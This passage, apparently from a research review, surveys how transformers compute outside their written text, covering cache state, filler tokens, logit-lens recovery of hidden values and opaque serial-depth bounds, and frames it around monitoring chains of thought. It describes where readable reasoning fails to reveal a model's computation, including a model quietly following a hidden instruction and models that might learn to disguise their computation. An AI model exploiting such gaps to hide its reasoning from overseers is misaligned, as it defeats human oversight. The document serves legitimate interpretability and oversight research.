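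| Llama 3 70B | 330,000 bytes |
| Qwen3-8B | About 147,000 bytes |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 bytes |

Magarshak gets a much larger figure, about 21 million bits (2.6 million bytes), for a model the size of Llama 3 70B, but assumes that each of its 64 attention heads has its own keys and values. In Llama 3 70B, each group of eight heads shares one set.

These sizes are a poor measure of how much information a cache adds to the text. The cache adds none if the full text is available. In that case, each new token contributes only the information a reader couldn't have predicted from the preceding text, which Magarshak puts at 3.3–4.3 bits on average for fluent English.

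After a program deletes text, the cache can add at most the information in the deleted text to what the remaining text contains. In Qwen3-8B, the keys and values of an average Memento summary take up almost 29 million bytes, while the 1,150 tokens of the deleted block fit into about 2,400, so the cache has more than enough room for the whole block. How much of the block it retains depends on what the model has learned to store and can later read, which only experiments can determine.

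### Relaying information past a sliding window

Memento keeps every summary, so later positions can always attend to the first one that had access to a result. A sliding window eventually drops even the positions that stored the result. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested whether information survives this by running five open models with a cache that held only the latest 512 positions, without training them for it. As a control, they recomputed the last 512 tokens from scratch.

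Each prompt contained a secret code, followed by filler text and a question about the code. The researchers compared the scores the model gave to four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The next table shows accuracy when the code was out of reach for only the last token of the prompt, and when it was out of reach for the last nine. (The second test also used a longer sentence to introduce the code.)

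| Model | Out of reach for 1 token | Out of reach for 9 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% |

These tests are easier than they look. The question takes up roughly the last ten tokens, so in the first column the models processed nearly all of it while the code was still in the cache. They could look up the code then and had to carry it forward only one token.

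A third test rules this out. The prompt began by announcing that a secret code would follow a certain marker, and the marker and code appeared later. The code left the cache before the question began, at least 32 tokens before the end of the prompt. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, still got 95.4% right on average, and Mistral got 54.2%. In another version, at least 512 tokens separated the announcement from the marker, so the announcement had also left the cache by the time the code appeared. Glimmer then got 62.9% right and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to chance. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know the code, Glimmer retrieved it about half the time in this version and Mistral about one time in five.

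Some of the filler tokens must have picked up the code while it was in the cache and passed it on, though DeLise and Cromelin did not trace which ones. Each relay moves the information up at least one layer and forward by no more than the length of the window. With L layers and a window of W tokens, it can travel at most

L(W − 1)

tokens. For 32 layers and a window of 512, that is 16,352 tokens. The formula gives the longest possible path, and most of the models lost the code long before that.

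Mistral and Glimmer are both designed with sliding windows, so they may have learned in training to pass information along. But the five models also differ in size, data and precision, so DeLise and Cromelin suggest training matched models to settle the question.

### The state when a program deletes context

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the cache itself as the state. If X_n is the cache after n tokens and w is the next token, then

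X_(n+1) = Φ(X_n, w)

for a fixed function Φ. This has the same form as the equation for a recurrent network. The paper also calls the cache a minimal summary of the past, which is wrong for a complete cache. Two lists of swaps that lead to the same cup order produce different caches, because the tokens can be read back from them. A complete cache is a state, but like the complete text it doesn't merge any histories.

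The text and the cache are equally sufficient as the state until part of the text is deleted. After a deletion, two runs can have the same remaining text, "three swaps done", but different cup orders in their activations, so they may continue differently. The remaining text is then no longer sufficient, and the state is that text together with the retained activations. A program can make the text sufficient again by recomputing the cache at every cut, as Delethink and PENCIL do. In the Memento experiment, recomputing the cache lowered the score by 15 points.

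A sliding window resembles a recurrent network more closely because it overwrites a fixed-size state, but its memory is more limited. A recurrent network can remember whether a lamp is on for any length of time. In the 32-layer example, a transformer that writes nothing about the lamp can't be influenced by a switch flipped 20,000 tokens ago. It can keep track of the lamp for longer only by writing down the lamp's state again before the information runs out of layers.

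If the developer saves the deleted text, someone reconstructing what a model did can rebuild the retained activations, the missing part of the state, from the weights, the full record of tokens and the times of the deletions. They would still have to work out what those activations mean, just as researchers had to interpret the state vectors of recurrent networks.

Training may also affect how a model divides its state between text and activations. Kontonis and colleagues trained their Qwen3-8B further with reinforcement learning while keeping the summaries' activations, and its accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 57.3% to 64.9%. The reward depended on the answer, so it didn't favor writing a result down over storing it only in the cache. They ran the recomputation test only on the model before this training, so it is unknown whether the model came to rely more on its activations.

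## Computation over filler tokens

Filler tokens are tokens, such as dots or counting sequences, that are unrelated to the problem. In most experiments, researchers put the same filler after every question, so the filler can't carry information about the problem. If a model answers better after 100 dots than after none, any results it computed at those positions must be in its activations.

### More positions but no more steps

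Suppose a program puts a row of dots between a list of cup swaps and the answer. Each dot can attend to the swaps, so one dot's activations could hold the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, and the next dot's activations could hold the combined effect of swaps 3 and 4. A later position could combine the two in a higher layer. But every dot enters the first layer as the same dot, regardless of what the model has computed so far. Adding a hundred dots therefore gives the model a hundred more positions to compute at in parallel, but doesn't let it carry out a longer chain of steps than its layers allow.

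| | Written cup orders | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| What returns to the first layer | The latest order | Nothing about the cups |
| Longest chain of steps | Grows with the number of tokens | Limited by the number of layers |
| Can the hardware process all the tokens at once? | No, each depends on the one before | Yes, the program knows them in advance |
| What a reader learns | The order after each swap | Nothing |

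The limit on serial steps also applies if the model generates a fixed number of dots itself, one at a time, because a dot doesn't carry a result from one pass to the next.

### What padding adds in theory

Theorists already knew that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of filler tokens is polynomial in the input length n. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that such transformers can solve every problem in TC0, at least with the idealised attention of their earlier work and numerical precision that grows with log n.

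The proof uses a logical description of TC0. Each problem in the class has a formula that uses variables for input positions and conditions such as "for some position", "for every position" or "for most pairs of positions". If the formula has k variables and the input has length n, the transformer gets n^k filler tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables.

Take the input "aba" and the claim that every letter also occurs at some other position. This needs two variables, i for the letter and j for the other position, so the transformer gets nine filler tokens. Each one looks up two letters and checks whether they match and stand at different positions:

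| | j = 1 (a) | j = 2 (b) | j = 3 (a) | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 (a) | No | No | Yes | 1/3 |
| i = 2 (b) | No | No | No | 0 |
| i = 3 (a) | Yes | No | No | 1/3 |

An attention head then computes the share of matches in each row. A share above 1/(2n), here 1/6, means that row's letter has at least one match. The next layer computes the share of rows with a match and compares it with (2n − 1)/(2n), here 5/6. Only two of the three rows have a match, so the claim is false. For "most", the transformer would compare the share with 1/2. An input of 100 letters would need 10,000 filler tokens but no extra layers.

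Merrill and Sabharwal describe adding filler tokens as adding width to the computation. Repeating a block of layers adds depth instead, and combining the two methods takes transformers beyond TC0 under standard assumptions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that the type of attention and the size of the vectors make little difference to what padded transformers can do, but that constant precision limits them to the smaller class AC0.

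Since padded transformers stay within TC0, adding dots doesn't lift the limit on the five-cup task as writing out the orders does.

The theory doesn't predict which tasks filler tokens will help with in practice. In *Ceiling of a Task*, filler didn't help even on the two tasks that have a constant-depth shortcut, perhaps because the models had room for a shortcut but had never learned one.

### From no benefit to a benefit without training

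In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's chain of thought with dots and found no benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) traces how this picture changed. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only if they were also trained on chains of thought that broke the same task into parallel steps. Goyal, Ji and colleagues tried special pause tokens in *Think Before You Speak* (2024). Models pretrained with these tokens improved on several tests, but adding the tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

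In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs Can Use Filler Tokens* that recent commercial models did better on mathematics problems when given filler tokens, although he had not trained them to use filler. He showed each model ten solved problems and told it to answer immediately, without reasoning. Repeating the problem several times also helped. In his later test, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

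The filler has to come after the question because tokens can't attend to later ones, as a commenter on the Redwood Research blog pointed out. Later experiments are consistent with this. With Claude Opus 4.5, filler after the question raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with 1.6 points for filler before it.

### Differences between models and tasks

Those figures for Opus come from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), which tested 13 models. The filler was usually the numbers from 1 to 100, and each prompt included ten solved examples. The table shows five of the models.

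| Model | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% and 57.0% | 71.8% and 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% and 61.7% | 96.0% and 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% and 32.7% | 70.6% and 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% and 22.8% | 92.0% and 95.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% and 9.7% | 69.6% and 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but this figure is unreliable. The model often ignored the instruction and wrote out its reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those answers, which may have left mostly easy problems.

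The researchers examined Qwen3-235B more closely with 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, Fibonacci numbers and digits of pi. Every kind helped the model count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped with nested arithmetic. The effect on multiplication depended on the kind of filler and the number of solved examples. The kinds that did the most harm without examples helped the most with five or ten. They also trained the model with reinforcement learning and with fine-tuning, but neither produced a benefit from filler that lasted at test time.

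Some of these effects have little to do with hidden computation. When a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, read a list of animal names before answering, its accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero because it wrote very long texts instead of short answers.

In another test, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Given no solved examples, Qwen3-235B got 57.3% of the multiplications right without filler and 60.9% with ordinary filler. With the restricted filler, accuracy was still 60.7%. The restricted positions can't have computed anything about the problem, so the benefit must have come from something else, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention. Higher accuracy with filler therefore doesn't by itself show that the model calculates at the filler positions.

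Filler can also help a model follow an instruction that the visible answer doesn't reveal. Opus 4.5 had a system prompt instruction to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. In those cases, it did so 33.5% of the time without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication was no less accurate on the remaining problems. This hidden computation is simple, since a product is odd only if both numbers are odd. The model didn't improve significantly on two harder conditions.

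### Filler in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

Brauer and colleagues looked directly for computation over filler tokens in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose four tasks that require the model to find intermediate values before it can answer. The prompt contained five solved examples with filler, and the model had to answer immediately.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
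|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% and 72% | |
| Add two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1% and 24.1% | 27.3% and 35.6% |
| Find a letter | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% and 70% | 69% and 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | See below | 31.1% and 61.0% | 18.4% and 36.4% |

Each problem is a system of equations that defines several variables with meaningless names, including some variables the question doesn't need. In one problem, bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Kimi K2 got somewhat easier equations because it did too poorly on the original ones, so the two models' scores on this task aren't comparable.

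These calculations have only a few steps, and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so a single forward pass could be deep enough to solve them without filler. This fits the idea that filler helps by giving the model more positions to compute in.

Dots, numbers and letters in order all helped about equally on the task with one fact, while scrambled sequences helped less. Accuracy stopped rising once the filler reached a certain length, and eventually fell. On the task with two facts, using a counting sequence as filler corrected 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers but must also have made many others wrong, since the net gain was small. An earlier comment on the Redwood Research blog reported no significant gain for DeepSeek V3, and the choice of task may explain the difference.

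The effect also appeared when a model wrote its own filler. Kimi K2.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing, solved 28.7% of the equations without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. These figures cover only the 927 of 1,300 attempts in which the model followed the required format.

### What the activations contain

Brauer and colleagues read the activations with the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as the network normally does only after its last layer. If the lens gives "74" a high probability at a dot, the activations there probably represent that number, although the model never writes it.

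On the task with two facts, the first atomic number appeared mainly at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model was right, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it was wrong, both numbers usually still appeared, but their sum did not. In DeepSeek V3, the sum was among the two strongest number tokens in 21.7% of correct cases and 2.0% of incorrect ones.

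Attention also shifted towards the filler. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer gave 15.8% of its attention to the question when there was no filler. This fell to 3–4% when filler was added, and the filler received 13% with ten dots and 18% with 100. Most of the remaining attention went to the instructions and solved examples. The filler positions attended to the question and to earlier filler, so information could reach the answer through them.

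The researchers then compared 25 dots with a written chain of thought on the equations. In the written chain, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as in a single pass without filler, but they were spread over more positions. This is consistent with filler adding width but no serial steps, though the researchers made the comparison by eye and on only one task.

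### Transplanting activations

Brauer and colleagues applied activation patching to DeepSeek V3's cache to test whether the model uses what is stored at the filler positions. They copied the keys and values at these positions from a donor question to a target question. For example, the donor question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the target question for the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. If the model uses what is stored at the filler positions, the copied keys and values should make 128 a more likely answer to the silicon question.

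With 100 dots and 500 pairs of this kind, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among possible next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases. This rate may be low because the model can still read the target question directly. It was higher, at 22%, when the model had originally got the donor question right and the target question wrong.

This alone doesn't show that the dots held Mozart's age, because they might have held only his name and the model could have retrieved his age later. The system of equations is a better test because there are no facts to retrieve. Across 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model gave that answer in 6.4% of cases. The intermediate variable was also much easier to find in the activations than the number it depended on, so the filler probably carried a result and not just a copy of the prompt.

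In the task with two facts, the causal effect came mainly from particular positions. The researchers used pairs of questions that differed only in the first fact. Copying all 53 positions in the filler region raised the donor's answer by 70 ranks. Copying only the 12 positions where the logit lens had often found the first number raised it by 65, while copying the other 41 raised it by 12 and never produced a complete swap. Results for the second number were similar.

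### Recovering the hidden values

So far, the researchers knew which numbers to look for. Brauer and colleagues also built a method that doesn't require this:

1. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network.
2. They subtracted each token's average probability across all questions, to remove tokens that appear regardless of the problem.
3. They added up the scores across positions and layers and kept the 50 strongest tokens.
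4. They gave this list to another language model, the judge, which saw neither the question nor the answer, and asked what the first model had been thinking about.

A value counted as recovered if it was among the top two candidates. For the task with two facts, both numbers had to be in the top two. The figures cover only questions the model answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

| Task and model | Recovered without a judge | Recovered with a judge |
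|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The judge's accuracy fell to about 1% when it received the list from a different question, so it wasn't simply inferring answers from the kind of task. But some of its success may come from its own knowledge. One list contained the Chinese word for boron, the word "Neptune" and the numbers 5 and 93, which are the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium. A judge with knowledge of chemistry can use the names to pick out the right numbers, or work out a number from the corresponding name.

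Two further controls tested this on the task with two facts. When Brauer and colleagues removed everything except numbers from DeepSeek V3's lists, the judge's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 36.4%. When they kept the names but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39.2% (the figure for Kimi K2 was 28.2%). They conclude that the judge chooses among numbers in the list rather than producing its own. This can't fully explain the results, because the judge sometimes found both correct numbers even after they had been removed from the list.

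The equations avoid the problem, because their variable names are meaningless and the judge added almost nothing to the score. In the example above, the target is 79, the value of cad. The value in this role was among the five strongest numbers in 95% of cases, the next product (158) in 86%, the answer (129) in 65%, the first product (100) in 42% and the starting value (50) in 22%. Someone with access to the activations can therefore often recover several steps of a calculation that does not appear in the text.

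But a list of values is not enough to make a state machine. For example, two atomic numbers stored at different dots are inputs to the same sum, and neither follows from the other. The method also doesn't reveal the rule that turns one value into the next. In these examples, the researchers already knew the rule because they had written the problems.

The method depends on values that correspond to recognisable tokens, such as a number, a city or an element. A cup order like CDEBA has no such token in an ordinary vocabulary, and the activations might represent it as five separate positions or in a form that the logit lens can't detect. Brauer and colleagues give similar warnings about goals, probability distributions and models that have learned to disguise their computation, but they didn't test any of these cases.

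## How much serial computation fits between two written tokens

Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, because only written tokens can carry results from later layers back to the first. They add that people can understand this text by default. The architecture limits how much a model can compute without writing, but which tasks exceed that limit depends on how many serial steps fit into one forward pass. A large model may do in one pass what a smaller one has to write out, and Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require writing as models get better at reasoning in their activations.

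### Counting steps in a circuit

The number of layers is only a rough measure of serial computation, because it isn't clear what counts as a layer. Attention takes more steps than a single matrix multiplication, and normalisation could be counted separately or not at all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuit depth. Each gate in their circuits counts as one step and does one simple operation on one or two numbers, such as adding them, multiplying them or replacing a negative number with 0 (ReLU).

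Because a gate takes at most two inputs, adding n numbers takes log2 n steps, rounded up. To add eight numbers, for example, a circuit adds four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last two, which takes three steps. The depth of a forward pass therefore grows slowly with the length of the text, whereas it is constant in the circuits that define TC0, where a gate can take any number of inputs.

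Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that passes through no node marked as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, the marked nodes are the tokens, so the longest such path covers a single forward pass, however many tokens the model writes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output.

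| Part of the network | Operations | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, ReLU | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers, ReLU | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

With eight units in each hidden layer, the depth would be 11, because each of the two sums would take one more step. A third hidden layer of four units would add four steps. Depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers but only logarithmically with their width.

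Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding this circuit is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues convert the network into some circuit and use its depth as an upper bound.

### From one layer to a whole model

Most operations in a transformer layer combine the D numbers of a vector, which takes on the order of log D steps. Attention also adds up values from as many as T positions, which takes another log T. For L layers, this gives a depth of

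O(L(log T + log D))

The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. Attention accounts for 71 of the steps, the feed-forward network for 28, adding the results to the incoming vector for 2, and four normalisations for the other 68. The remaining four layers attend to the whole text and take 151 + 2 log2 T steps each, or 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading in the tokens and producing the next one takes 48 more:

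22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log2 T | 4,490 |
| 4 billion | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log2 T | 6,206 |
| 12 billion | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log2 T | 8,754 |
| 27 billion | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log2 T | 11,662 |

Doubling the text length adds only 20 steps in the largest model. That model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

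Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the manual ones, because it misses some ways of merging steps. They also tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of the feed-forward networks in a layer. This model has about 11 billion active parameters, and the program gave it a bound of 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but part of the difference is because the test model has only 28 layers.

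Newer models show that the design doesn't guarantee a low bound. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran the program on two Gemma 4 models with a context of 256,000 tokens. It gave 13,750 steps for the 31-billion-parameter model and 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter one, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion parameters per token. Since the program works from the code, some of this difference may come from how Google implemented the two models.

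### A standard that applies before training

Sheffield and colleagues changed both the circuit and the rule for marking nodes. They count a model's tokens as interpretable only if the following conditions hold:

- The model first learned to produce these tokens by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Nearly every token it can write got its meaning from that training, or has a meaning that a person assigned to it, like the marker for the end of a text.
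- Nobody has modified the model to use the tokens as a code for another kind of data, such as activations.
- Training never works backwards through a token to adjust what came before it, as it does with a recurrent network's hidden vectors.

An ordinary chain of thought meets these conditions even if reinforcement learning later turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure developers can calculate from a model's design and training plan before training. They considered requiring the text to stay readable, but this would encourage developers to train the chain to look like clean English, which could make it less faithful. They also considered requiring the model to work equally well from paraphrased reasoning, but nobody can check that in advance either.

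In their circuits, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, they estimate a depth of

L × (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. The formula assumes that each attention head works with 128 numbers and that the feed-forward network is four times as wide as the vectors.

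Take a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer takes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. The more detailed formula behind this estimate divides them up as follows:

| Operation in one layer | Numbers to add up | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values | 8,192 | 13 |
| Compare a query with a key | 128 | 7 |
| Combine the values from all positions | 131,072 | 17 |
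| Convert the output of attention | 8,192 | 13 |
| First half of the feed-forward network | 8,192 | 13 |
| Second half of the feed-forward network | 32,768 | 15 |
| Everything else | | 8 |

The whole model has a depth of 64 × 86 = 5,504 steps. Doubling the context would add 64 steps, doubling the width would add 256, and doubling the number of layers would add 5,504. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the full computation can be about 5.5 million steps deep, but any path longer than 5,504 steps must pass through the written tokens.

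Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of their active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters would be about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing as it has, they expect depth to double every three to four years. Developers can lengthen a chain of thought much faster.

### Two bounds for the same model

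For the smallest Gemma 3 model in the earlier table, Sheffield and colleagues calculated a bound of 1,954 steps, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. The bound is lower because the circuit is more efficient; the model and context length are the same. Gemma's activations have 16 bits, so two fit into one 32-bit number and a gate can take in four activations at once. Consecutive operations, such as multiplying by a fixed weight and adding, can share a gate. Most of the normalisation also runs in parallel with other operations. Together, these savings reduce a layer with a 512-token window from 169 steps to 73.

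Comparing a number from one paper with a number from the other is therefore misleading. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open model with an ordinary chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. The figure for Gemma 4 is 21,235, but it comes from Google's program, which uses the less efficient kind of circuit. Under the newer definition, that figure is still a valid upper bound if the model uses numbers of at most 32 bits, though it may be far too high.

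A ratio of two depth estimates is safer than an absolute number if both estimates come from the same method. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers of models with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth and put the same effort into tightening both bounds.

### Judgement calls and a known flaw

The choice of interpretable nodes can affect opaque depth far more than the choice of gates. Some systems feed back a weighted mixture of several tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these mixtures as interpretable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because pretraining did not include them. If the 64-layer model reasoned for 1,000 steps using mixtures, its opaque depth would be 5,504 by the first rule and about 5.5 million by the second.

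Engels and colleagues faced the same choice with DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts a block of text and revises all of it in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes on a set of vectors as well as tokens. The bound is 608,016 steps if those vectors are opaque (28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model), but only 23,571 if they are interpretable (1.1 times). To decide, the researchers restricted the information in each vector to the eight most probable tokens. The model's scores on standard tests didn't get worse, which supports the lower figure. Sheffield and colleagues still count the vectors as opaque because they don't expect this kind of analysis to work as well on larger models.

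Sheffield and colleagues concede a flaw in their measure. By that measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much deeper than similar models because it rescales a small table of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers. Each rescaling takes about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. But the table has only 16 numbers and the rescaling has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any hidden reasoning. A developer could explain such a case without revealing much about the model. Kimi-K3, which is also unusually deep, is harder to judge. Its extra depth comes from a form of attention that updates a stored state. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from additional layers.

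### Available depth and used depth

Most of the 5,504 steps in the bound are additions inside large sums, so the bound doesn't mean the model can follow a chain of 5,504 inferences. The number of swaps in the five-cup task that fit into the 64 layers depends on the method. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, a whole pass carries out one swap. If the model could apply one swap per layer, it could handle 64, each taking 86 steps of depth. If it combined swaps in pairs and needed one layer per round of pairing, ten layers would be enough for about 1,000 swaps.

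Trained models may also leave much of their depth unused. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that deeper models mostly spread the same kind of computation over more layers. In the second half of the network, they mainly refined their prediction of the next token. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that larger models use about the same fraction of their layers as smaller ones. It also compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of thought. These versions did not use significantly more of their depth, so their better reasoning probably doesn't come from deeper computation within each pass.

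The bound could also underestimate how much serial computation a network does. The definition uses the shallowest circuit for a function, but a network may compute the same function in many more serial steps. In theory, an enormous table of answers could replace any computation. The size limit excludes complete tables, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that other artificial shortcuts may remain. They suggest that for practical decisions, experts should perhaps consider only natural circuits.

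### Linking facts without writing

Researchers can test how much a model does in a single pass by asking it questions that require linking facts and having it answer immediately. For example, to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But it could also get the answer right by associating an American actress with her country. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject, such as Johansson, might have appeared together with the answer in the training data (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

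Invented facts rule out such associations more reliably. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two of these facts without writing out their reasoning, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens, Llama 3 8B has a depth of 2,496 steps by the formula above. Two lookups should easily fit within that, so a lack of depth probably didn't cause the failure.

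The order of the layers may be part of the problem. If a model works out the year in layer 20 but can retrieve the Olympic host only in lower layers, the year comes too late to use unless the model writes it down. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could link two facts reliably if the second step resembled their training data. Otherwise they failed, even when they had learned both facts. The paper proposes running the same layers repeatedly, which would make the output of one step more like the inputs the next step was trained on.

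Models can have difficulty linking facts even when those facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch on questions where they had to follow one link to find a person's birth year. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and all other models stayed within five points of guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

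Some large commercial models can do more. In the filler-token experiments of Greenblatt and of Baherwani and colleagues, they could sometimes link three facts or solve nested arithmetic problems even without filler. But we can't tell from correct answers to arithmetic problems how many serial steps a model took. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that models do arithmetic with many simple rules that work in parallel rather than a single step-by-step procedure.

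Sheffield and colleagues consider such tests valuable and closer to what matters than circuit depth, but difficult to standardise. A model told to answer immediately may perform below its ability. Fine-tuning could fix that, but it could also teach the model new abilities. A developer can run such tests only once the model exists, whereas it can calculate circuit depth in advance.

### Training written steps into the forward pass

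Developers can also train a model to stop writing steps it once needed. In a method Deng, Choi and Shieber introduced in 2024, called internalised or implicit chain of thought, the model first learns to write a full chain of thought. Training then gradually removes the intermediate steps until the model gives the answer directly. For the cup task, training would start with every cup order written out, then remove the first, then the second, and so on until only the final order remained.

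Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a version of this works for a harder kind of parity. The input contains n bits, but only k of them count, and the model has to learn which ones. Suppose k is 16. The full chain first gives the parity of eight pairs, then combines these results into four, two and finally one, which is the answer. Deng and colleagues' method would remove one result at a time. Huang and colleagues remove a whole level at once:

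| Training stage | Results the model can still read as written steps | Levels computed only in activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | None |
| 2 | All except the first eight | First |
| 3 | The last three | First and second |
| 4 | None before the answer | First to third |

After four stages, a four-layer model computes one level per layer and answers in a single pass. In general, this takes log2 k layers instead of a number of written steps proportional to k. The positions of the removed tokens remain, filled with zeros, and the model uses them to compute in parallel, as it might use filler tokens.

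Written steps are useful here mainly for learning. Even without them, a network with log2 k layers could compute the answer, but training would hardly ever find the right weights. Earlier theoretical work showed that, with a polynomial number of examples and training steps, standard methods based on noisy gradients do little better than guessing. If training shows the steps and then removes them, a polynomial number of examples is enough, because at each stage the model has to learn only one new level while the levels below it already work.

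The proof applies to a simplified transformer in which attention depends only on position, the feed-forward part is fixed, and a special mask lets each level read only the levels below it. Huang and colleagues confirmed the theory in experiments with multi-layer transformers. But parity is an easy task for parallel computation, and no training could do the same for the five-cup task at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. For lists up to a fixed length, the pairwise method would fit into a deep enough model, and removing written cup orders in the right sequence might help the model find it.

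Sheffield and colleagues point out that this kind of training doesn't increase opaque serial depth, because the model has the same layers and the same tokens as before. But a person reading its output loses information. In the 16-bit example, the first version of the model writes 14 intermediate results before the answer, and the last version writes only the answer.

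## Architectures that carry state past the tokens

Even a transformer trained to skip written steps feeds only the sampled token back into its first layer. Several newer designs also pass vectors from one step to the next. When a model uses these vectors to reason over several steps without writing them down, researchers call this latent reasoning. The table shows where each design sends its state and what its opaque serial depth mainly depends on.

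| Design | Route of the state | Opaque depth grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Up through the layers | Layers |
| Mamba or DeltaNet layers | Sideways, to the same layer at the next token | Layers, and slowly with text length |
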